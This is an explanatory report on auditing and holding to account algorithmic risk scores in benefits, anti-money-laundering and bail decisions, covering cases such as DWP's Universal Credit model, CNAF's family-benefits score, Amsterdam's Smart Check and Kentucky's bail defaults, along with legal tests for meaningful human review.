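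Factors other than batching can also change a model's answer to the same request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which researchers sent requests one at a time so that batches could not vary. Answers could still change when the server reused stored work from earlier requests, but they repeated exactly when the researchers turned that feature off. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider may also replace a model without changing its name.

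*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly between runs, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. If a bank asks a model whether to report a payment, the answer should therefore be fairly stable for obvious cases and least stable for borderline ones. The paper measured language models in general, not their performance on fraud claims or money-laundering alerts, so it does not show how often a compliance decision would change.

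Engineers can make the answers repeatable by forcing the server to do its sums in the same order whatever the batch, but this slows the server down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. An organisation would then need about 2.3 times as many machines for the same work. An agency that scores a few thousand claims a day could probably afford this, but a company that serves millions of users might not offer it.

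Repeatability can also hide doubt. If a bank asks a model the same question 20 times and gets "report" 11 times and "do not report" 9 times, it learns that the case is borderline. A server set up for repeatability would return the same one of those answers all 20 times. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against forcing models to be repeatable at all. For decisions about people, a sensible compromise is to run the model several times, send mixed results to an official, and keep all the answers.

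### How consistent are people?

Human officials can be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, the law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. If those two judges had heard the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 in every 100. Two of the Catalan models disagreed on 9 in 100. This comparison favors the models, because it compares an extreme pair of judges with a typical pair of models, but the gap is very large.

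People can be inconsistent even when software selects the cases. On 6 May 2025 the Dutch central bank, DNB, fined bunq €2.6 million for poorly monitoring four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions to the Dutch financial intelligence unit but not others with similar characteristics.

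One of the four customers traded heavily in cryptocurrency and often made long runs of identical payments. In one run of 20, bunq reported the first ten but not the last ten, and an analyst described one of the unreported payments as "normal activity". bunq reported the customer's rent for one period but not for another. It also reported a payment that, according to its own notes, the customer had credibly explained. Only 54 of the 248 alerts on him came with any explanation, and DNB could not work out why bunq had reported 70 of his transactions. It suspected that different analysts had judged similar payments differently.

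bunq objected to the fine. It said that its analysts often reviewed alerts in batches, that each report to the authorities gave a reason, and that DNB had not shown that any of the unreported payments were unusual. It also complained that DNB was again telling it to do "more" without saying how much, as in the dispute over customer checks that bunq largely won in 2022.

DNB rejected the objection on 14 October 2025, replying in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025) that bunq had never handed over the reports that supposedly contained its reasons. According to DNB, a bank that reports one transaction should also report comparable ones, or clearly explain why a particular case is different. Doing neither suggests that the bank's monitoring is inadequate.

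DNB's argument is stronger. If 20 identical payments deserved the same treatment, bunq got ten of them wrong, and DNB did not have to prove which ten. Bunq could have had a good reason to stop partway, such as the authorities already knowing about the customer. One analyst cleared a payment partly because bunq had already reported the customer, but bunq did not apply that reasoning consistently.

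A fixed score would probably have treated the 20 payments alike, but it would not always meet DNB's standard. An agency can show that Ben scored 0.71 and Anna 0.69, but the scores do not explain what made his case different from hers.

The fine is not final. bunq appealed to the courts on 24 November 2025, and there is no sign of a ruling yet.

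## How can an auditor check decisions based on probabilities?

Suppose Ben, whose payments the agency suspended at a score of 0.71, turns out to be honest. This does not show that his score was wrong, because if the model is calibrated, 29 of every 100 people who score 0.71 are honest. An auditor can check whether the agency followed its procedure in Ben's case, but needs many cases to check whether the model's scores are accurate.

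A single wrong result is stronger evidence against a model when the score is extreme. If a model gives an honest person a score of 0.999, either something very unlikely has happened or the model is overconfident, and overconfidence is often the more likely explanation.

### Replaying one decision

An auditor can check a single decision by running the same data through the same model and comparing the result with what the agency did. This requires six records, most of which an agency cannot reconstruct later.

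| Record | In Ben's case | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The rent, household and bank details held when the model ran | A wrong or outdated fact |
| Model version | The exact model, in a form that still runs | An unapproved or withdrawn model |
| Score | 0.71 | A replay that gives a different number |
| Threshold in force | 0.70, with the date and the approver | A threshold nobody authorised |
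| Action | Payments suspended on 3 March | An action harsher than the approved one |
| Reviewer | The official's name, reasons and any override | A review that never took place |

The agency has to save the inputs as they were when the decision was made. If Ben's file now shows a new address, a replay with today's data might give 0.64, and nobody could tell whether the model or the address explained the difference. A version number is also useless if the agency has deleted the model it refers to. If a language model's answers vary between runs, the agency should keep the original answers too, because a replay may not reproduce them.

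Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life, so that providers and the organisations using the systems can spot risks and monitor how they work. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. For remote face recognition, the Act lists what logs must contain at a minimum, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for benefit decisions, so a log could meet the general requirement without recording the probability threshold that triggered a decision.

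Six months is also shorter than most disputes. The Hesse authority alone took 20 months to reject OQ's complaint about SCHUFA. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would often have nothing to replay by the time a court asked. Keeping personal data for years is risky too, so it would be sensible to keep the logs until the deadline for an appeal, and longer if somebody appeals.

### Checking the scores as a whole

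Reproducing every decision in a replay shows only that the agency applied its model correctly. Validation, which is done independently of the developers, checks whether the model works for its intended use. Validators examine the model's design and data, compare its scores with real outcomes, and repeat the comparison as conditions change.

A calibration check groups cases by score and counts how many turned out to be true. For example, Ben's agency might investigate 4,000 randomly chosen claims, whatever their scores:

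| Score | Claims | Frauds expected from the scores | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 3,000 | 120 | 126 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 180 | 171 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 112 |
| 0.7 and above | 200 | 160 | 118 |

The model's error is concentrated in the top group, where it predicts fraud in 80% of claims and the true share is 59%. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large in 200 claims. The overall gap looks tolerable, with fraud predicted in 14.5% of claims and found by investigators in 13.2%. The error in the top group matters because the agency suspends people whose claims score 0.70 or higher, a threshold it can justify only if at least 70% of those claims are fraudulent.

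Validators also compare error rates between groups, and the result can depend on which rates they choose. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, with fraud in 10% of the first group's and 5% of the second's. In both groups, the model catches 60% of frauds, and 40% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. It flags 900 of the 9,000 honest claims in the first group (10%) and 450 of the 9,500 in the second (4.7%). A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an honest claim is about twice as likely to be flagged in the first.

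The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model whose flags are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both. An auditor who reports only one of these measures can make the same model look fair or unfair, depending on which one they choose.

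### The cases nobody investigates

Agencies usually investigate only the cases they flag, so missed fraud can rise without appearing in their records. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, threshold A flags 6,300, of which 1,400 are fraudulent, and misses 600 frauds. Suppose fraudsters then invent a method the model does not recognise, and missed frauds rise to 3,000. The agency still flags 6,300 claims and 22% of its flags are still right, so its records look the same as before.

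Retraining on such records can make the problem worse. If an agency checks 1,000 claims in one district and 100 in another, and 5% are fraudulent in both, it finds 50 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. If a developer treats every unchecked claim as honest, the model would learn that the first district has far more fraud. It would then direct more checks there, and the additional fraud found would appear to confirm the pattern.

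An auditor can estimate how many frauds were missed by investigating a random sample of unflagged cases, though this takes more cases than people expect. Threshold A leaves 93,700 claims unflagged, of which 0.64% are fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about six frauds, so the agency could conclude only that it had missed between 200 and 1,200 in total. A sample of 10,000 would narrow this range to roughly 460 to 770, but would cost £500,000 at £50 a check.

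An agency can spend less on checks by sampling claims more heavily where fraud is more likely. If it checks one in ten claims with middling scores and one in a hundred with low scores, it estimates total fraud by counting each fraud found in the first group as ten and each in the second as a hundred. Unlike below-threshold testing, this method covers the whole range of scores.

Even with a good sample, the results depend on how investigators judge the claims. If they know which claims the model flagged, they may examine those more closely. They may also record a claim as fraud because the claimant never answered a letter. The auditor should therefore hide the scores from investigators where possible and ask what evidence they accepted as proof of fraud.

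### New guidance for American banks

Banks have validated models for longer than benefit agencies have. US banks did so for 15 years under guidance known as SR 11-7, which three federal regulators replaced on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew its examiners' handbook on models and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

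SR 26-2 keeps the main ideas of earlier guidance and describes validation, comparison of outputs with outcomes, ongoing monitoring, and "effective challenge" by experts who are independent and senior enough to force changes. Banks should validate the models they buy as well as those they build, even if the vendor withholds the code. They should generally validate a model before first using it, but may start using it earlier if the need is urgent and they add other controls.

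The guidance has limited reach. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing. They also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they note in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

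The argument for this flexibility is that models vary widely in the harm they can do. A bank that must validate a minor marketing model as thoroughly as its fraud model has less time for the fraud model. Small banks had also read the old guidance as requiring yearly validation, although the OCC had already told them it did not. Guidance is not law, and rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from it, so the sentence about criticism changed less than it seems to.

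However, an auditor inside a bank now has less to cite. When validation is firmly expected, the auditor can report its absence as a finding by itself. Now a manager can reply that the bank has tailored its practice to its risks, and the auditor has to show that the missing validation is unsafe or breaks a law, which is hard before anything goes wrong. U.S. Bank kept its alert caps for years despite repeated warnings from its supervisor, so gentler guidance probably would not have persuaded it to remove them sooner.

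SR 26-2's exclusions also leave gaps around the score. The guidance excludes rules without a theory behind them, and some of the fixed queries that banks run on transactions may count as such rules. It also excludes a language model that reads the resulting alerts. A bank could build its monitoring from these two parts and have no "model" to validate, though SR 26-2 tells banks to work out suitable controls for whatever it leaves out. New York's Part 504 still requires the banks it covers to test the whole system. The federal regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, which may eventually fill the gap.

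It seems reasonable to let a bank choose how to validate a model, but less reasonable to let it choose whether to keep the records. If it stores the scores and outcomes, it can run a calibration check later.

### Universal Credit advances

In 2024-25 the DWP model for benefit advances found fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample did, but the meaning of that figure depends on how DWP drew the sample. DWP says the sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP drew the same fraction of each group, in which case the sample mirrors all requests. If each group had made up half the sample, no model could have found fraud more than twice as often as the sample did.

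DWP also published ratios, rather than rates, showing how its referrals and refusals differed between groups. The ratios below compare each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
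| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model does badly for older claimants. It refers people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but staff refuse a much smaller share of those referrals. The figure of 49 for the oldest group covers only 0.1% of the requests, because few people over 65 can claim Universal Credit.

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. The NAO describes them as over-referred, but their referrals end in refusal about as often as those of UK nationals, so the model's flags are about equally reliable for both groups. An honest non-UK national is still about 2.3 times as likely as an honest UK national to face a delay. The IMA found that nationality is not a risk factor, which is compatible with these figures because other inputs can vary with nationality. An auditor therefore needs to check the results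 as well as the inputs. Refusals may also overstate fraud among people who find it harder to produce British documents.

An auditor can use the ratios to estimate the share of requests that the model flags, which DWP withholds. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of the oldest group, so it flagged at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44 (100 divided by 49.24) and at most 6% of any other group under 66. If it flagged under 6% of all requests and was 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud, it still missed most of the fraudulent requests, catching at most about 17% of them.

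The savings are also modest, at £4.4 million since May 2022 according to the NAO. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP did not answer when asked whether the model had saved more than it cost. The model might still deter fraudsters, but a comparison with random checks cannot measure deterrence.

The audit does not cover race, sex or disability. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the claimants concerned have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered them. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP could probably fill this gap by surveying a random sample of claimants and keeping the answers from the staff who decide claims.

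Most of what is known came out because outsiders pressed for it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an earlier analysis through a freedom of information request. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The reply may be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to an employee for review, but it shows that what outsiders learn depends heavily on how they word their questions.

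DWP promised to retrain the model and later sent Parliament's spending committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July. The 2024-25 figures may therefore already be out of date. DWP may also use a model on a much larger scale. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing one to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. The NAO reports that this review programme had covered 1.15 million claims by March 2025, with estimated savings of £581 million.

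### The French family-benefits score

CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, scores every recipient household each month. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a higher probability of overpayment, according to a translated court document from Amnesty International (2024). Local offices use a list ranked by score to help choose whom to check. The model is designed to detect overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months, intentional or not. Only 7% of the checks it prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

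On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new version of its model, which its offices had just begun to use. The accompanying note, CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), lists the variables and their odds ratios. An odds ratio is the number by which a variable multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. Outsiders can therefore follow the calculation, which they cannot do for the British model.

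Suppose a household has a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9. For months before the authorities began filling in income declarations automatically, receiving more than €250 a month in the in-work benefit multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises the risk to 23%. Having a child over 19 in the household multiplies the odds by another 1.5, which raises the risk to 31%. The note gives a reason for each factor, such as parents forgetting to declare an older child's earnings.

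The training data are better than most. CNAF used 12,000 files that it had selected at random and checked, so the model did not just learn whom inspectors used to suspect. Of these files, 18% had a large overpayment. CNAF left out sex, address, nationality and previous checks, and it freezes the model for several years. But 12,000 files is a small sample for comparing errors between groups. A group that makes up 5% of recipients would have about 600 files in the sample, with perhaps 30 among the highest scores. Thirty files are too few to estimate the group's error rate to within 15 percentage points.

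The note concludes that any indirect effects on protected groups are justified, but gives no figures. The organisations suing CNAF obtained an internal study from October 2025 that does. Their court pleading of 30 January 2026, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, reports that three groups are over-represented in the top 5% of scores in both the old and new versions: single parents (particularly single mothers), people on low incomes, and households in which the claimant or partner comes from outside the EU.

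CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. The claimants replied that the study covered all recipients in 2024, so sampling error could not explain the result. Their argument is stronger, although the study counted people with high scores rather than the people inspectors checked. The two groups overlap heavily because inspectors check nearly everyone in the top 1% of scores, according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee.

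These groups could be over-represented even if the score is accurate about them. Single mothers may be overpaid more often because their benefits depend on more facts that change, in which case random checks would also find more errors among them. To test the score's accuracy, an auditor would need to compare how often high-scoring single mothers and other high scorers turn out to have been paid correctly. That comparison would not settle whether the state may concentrate home visits on poor families because their benefits are complicated, which is a legal and political question. CNAF argues that the alternatives also burden some groups, since random selection would mean more checks on households with no income.

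CNAF plans to compare the model's results with those from random selection and from checking the households that receive the most money. The second comparison is especially useful because a score that did no better than ranking households by the amount they receive would be hard to justify.

Fifteen organisations brought the challenge, case 498440, to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading the case, reports that ten more have joined and that the national ombudsman has told the court the score discriminates. The group expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wants the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

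The case also shows why it is important to keep and disclose old versions. The claimants are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when CNAF was using a model built in 2018. The code CNAF released in January 2026 was for that model's replacement. Two weeks later the claimants were still asking for the older version, without which nobody outside CNAF can recalculate the scores that led to the case.

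### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to pick out social assistance applications that deserved an investigation. The city tested it for bias before putting it into general use, and then dropped it. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which had access to the city's model and data, published a joint investigation of the model. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims, but not nationality, sex or age.

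The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. It had learned from about 3,400 past investigations of people chosen by city staff. In response, the developers reweighted the data, giving some past cases more influence than others during training. In tests on past cases, this largely removed the difference.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

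Smart Check faced a more demanding test than the British DWP model because it had to outperform caseworkers rather than random selection. A city can defend some remaining bias if a tool clearly spares honest applicants or finds more errors, but Smart Check offered neither benefit.

The pilot was too small to show why the bias changed direction. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, the reweighting may have overcorrected, and some of the change may have been chance. For example, if a pilot flags 100 women and 100 men, and 60 of the women and 50 of the men turn out to be honest, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 14 points. A longer pilot could have reduced the margin of error, but it would have exposed more applicants to a model that had not yet shown any benefit.

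## Does human review make these decisions accountable?

Many organisations have a person review the score before they act on it. A DWP employee approves or declines each flagged advance, and an official checks each match against air passenger data. This review can exempt a decision entirely from the legal restrictions on automation, so it matters who counts as a reviewer and what reviewers do in practice.

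### What the law asks of a reviewer

Four laws set the main tests:

| Law | Decisions it covers | What it asks of human review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly serious effects | Authority and competence to change the decision, and a look at all the relevant data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Those made with listed high-risk systems | Understanding of the system's limits, awareness of over-reliance, and power to override or stop it |
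| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Taking on, refusing or keeping a customer, and changing how closely a bank checks them | "Meaningful" intervention to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions by businesses | Ability to interpret the output, review of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the result |

Under EU guidelines on the GDPR, human review must be more than a token gesture. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The Dutch data protection authority noted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

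Companies can face large fines for leaving people out of these decisions. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Uber's system deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost income. Uber has appealed. Fines of this size give companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, but they don't ensure that the reviewer does the job well.

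Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires whoever builds the system to design it so that people can oversee it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the uses in Annex III, these duties start in December 2027.

The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, is stricter than the GDPR in one way. The GDPR has exceptions for consent and contracts, but the regulation has no such exceptions for the decisions it lists. However, the list does not include holding a payment on an existing customer's account or filing a suspicious activity report.

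The National Law Review sets out California's three-part test. A decision that passes it falls outside the state's rules on automated decisions, as the law firm Manatt explains in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. A business that copied DWP's method of hiding the score from the employee would probably fail the test, because its reviewers could not interpret an output they never saw. Yet hiding the score is one of the surest ways to stop reviewers from simply agreeing with it.

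None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### Do people follow wrong scores?

Human reviewers can follow a tool despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or ignore a tool that is usually right (algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 hiring scenarios. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes swayed by them.

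The CVs were of similar quality, so no single recommendation was obviously wrong. The bias was visible only in the pattern across recommendations, which someone reviewing a few cases at a time would struggle to notice. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers are a weak defence against a biased model, but it doesn't show that they would accept an obvious mistake about one person.

Professionals in a European Commission experiment were much less likely to follow the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that used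 both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Its advice still affected their choices. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. A small, consistent effect across thousands of decisions can change the overall result, even if reviewers reject much of the advice.

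Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, by about the same amount with or without AI. The AI did not make people more prejudiced, but their prejudices still affected their choices when they could override it.

A subtler risk is selective adherence, which means following a score mainly when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in Dutch experiments published in 2023. In one experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, conducted soon after a national scandal over the use of an algorithm to help accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made officials more careful. The researchers did not find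 in any of their experiments that people trusted algorithms more than human experts.

These results do not support a general rule that people defer to computers, which suggests that an agency needs to test its own reviewers on its own cases.

### Kentucky's bail defaults

Kentucky had scored defendants before trial since 1976, but judges could choose whether to use the scores. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the scores and tied a default decision to them. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias* explains that judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, but could override this default if they gave a reason.

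Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overrode the default, which was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The share who got out before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it to 100%. Within a couple of years, it had fallen below 63%.

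The default still changed many decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the law with high-risk cases, which had no lenient default. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. Judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, so new information could explain only part of the rise. For cases near the line between moderate and high risk, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation itself.

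These findings are compatible. A 50% rise from a low starting point can still leave judges setting money bail in most cases. Also, some defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home, so releasing them without bail doesn't raise the overall release rate.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the consequences of their mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the default can share the blame with whoever designed it. Kentucky's judges are elected, so this protection matters to them. In Kentucky it encouraged leniency towards people the state considered fairly safe, but it could also encourage a benefit official to suspend a payment because the software recommended it.

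Judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, according to slides by Albright. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Part of the racial gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the default more often. The law required a written reason for each override, but a reason does little for accountability if nobody reads it, and The Intercept reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores.

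### A fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has better evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has scored most reports from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will later remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the system labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

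A fault then produced some wrong scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers responded to errors that would have been unethical to create on purpose. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They resisted the mistaken labels only modestly, since 57% is still above the roughly 45% of reports they investigated overall. But the faulty scores were usually close to the correct ones, so many of the wrongly labelled families may have been near the threshold.

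Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well. Of the families they visited, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers took some notice of the tool. Among reports that a working system would have labelled mandatory, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find the racial pattern seen in Kentucky.

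The researchers suggest several reasons for the result, but could not test them separately. Workers could still open the original records, where the correct information was visible. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Finally, the tool did not explain its scores, and an explanation might have reassured workers and discouraged them from checking the records. The second reason is worrying for the future because staff hired since 2016 have never done the job without a score.

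### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks oversight rules can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. A government can then use the promise of human review to justify a tool it should have rejected as inaccurate or unfair. When the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

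Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the agency's plan for human oversight. The public could then review that justification.

Some European officials accept part of this. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the hiring and lending experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The EU's data protection supervisor published a report on common flawed assumptions about oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The British police also fit Green's account. They defended a low face-matching threshold by pointing to human checks that inspectors later found were sometimes inadequate.

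The reply to Green is that reviewers catch errors when they have training, time, independent information and the power to refuse. Allegheny's workers had most of these, and full automation would have acted on every faulty score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, give some support to both sides. They found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

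A reviewer's information probably matters more than their effort. A bail judge has to predict what someone will do, and nothing in the file can settle that. By the time an official reviews a fraud score, the fraud has usually either happened or not, and a bank statement may show which. Review is therefore more promising for fraud scores than for bail scores, as long as the official can get the statement. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little except guess whether the model is right.

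Green's argument is a convincing criticism of laws that require a reviewer without checking what the reviewer achieves, but a less convincing reason to expect every reviewer to fail. His remedy is also consistent with the Allegheny result, since an agency with reviewers like Allegheny's could produce evidence that they work.

### How to tell whether review is real

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommended actions that reviewers reject. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it, or that the model is nearly always right. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims, of which 100 are honest, and two reviewers each see all of them:

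| | Overrides | Honest claimants cleared | Frauds let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who reads the files | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first catches nine times as many errors. A high override rate also proves little, as Kentucky's judges show.

The override rate becomes useful once the agency knows how many of its flags are wrong. In the earlier invented example, threshold B flagged 1,780 claims, of which 980 were honest. If reviewers overrode 5% of the flags, they would clear at most 89 honest claimants and leave at least 891 facing the action. To learn which overrides were right, the agency should investigate a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. It should also compare override rates between groups with the same scores, which is how researchers found the racial gap in Kentucky.

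Reviewers can agree with a score without relying on it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a trial that randomly varied whether a judge received a pretrial risk score. Higher scores went with harsher decisions, but providing the score had little effect on average. The judge would presumably have reached similar decisions from the same facts without it. An agency could run a similar trial by hiding the score in a random half of cases. The result is easier to interpret if the agency knows what else the reviewers saw. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in Utah where judges decided from paper files and the researchers could see everything in them.

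An agency can directly measure how often reviewers catch wrong scores by using test cases. It takes closed cases with known answers, gives some of them wrong scores, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer approves all 30 wrongly flagged test cases, the agency can be about 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than one such error in ten. The tests should include scores that are too low as well as too high, since Allegheny's workers handled the two differently. The agency must also make sure no test case triggers action against a real person.

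Review times can show that proper review was impossible, even if reviewers had the authority to change the result. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the reporting.

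An official with 150 working hours a month and 1,780 flagged claims has about five minutes for each. If reading the payslips and bank statements takes 20 minutes, the official can properly review only 450 claims, and the other 1,330 get no real review. A longer average review time would not prove that reviews are careful, because staff can leave a file open while doing something else. It helps to record whether staff opened the documents and whether they spent longer on borderline cases than on obvious ones.

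An agency that collects these figures can show a court or regulator what its reviewers achieve, though the figures may show that they achieve nothing. A reviewer who approves every planted error has little actual influence on the result, so under the GDPR guidelines the agency would struggle to argue that its decisions are not solely automated.

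## Who answers when a score leads to a wrong decision?

The reviewer who approves a wrongful suspension handles the case last, but people the claimant never meets usually have more influence on the result.

| Role | What it controls | What it usually cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as an employer | Whether the recorded facts are right | What anyone infers from them |
| Developer | The model's inputs, training data and accuracy | What a high score triggers |
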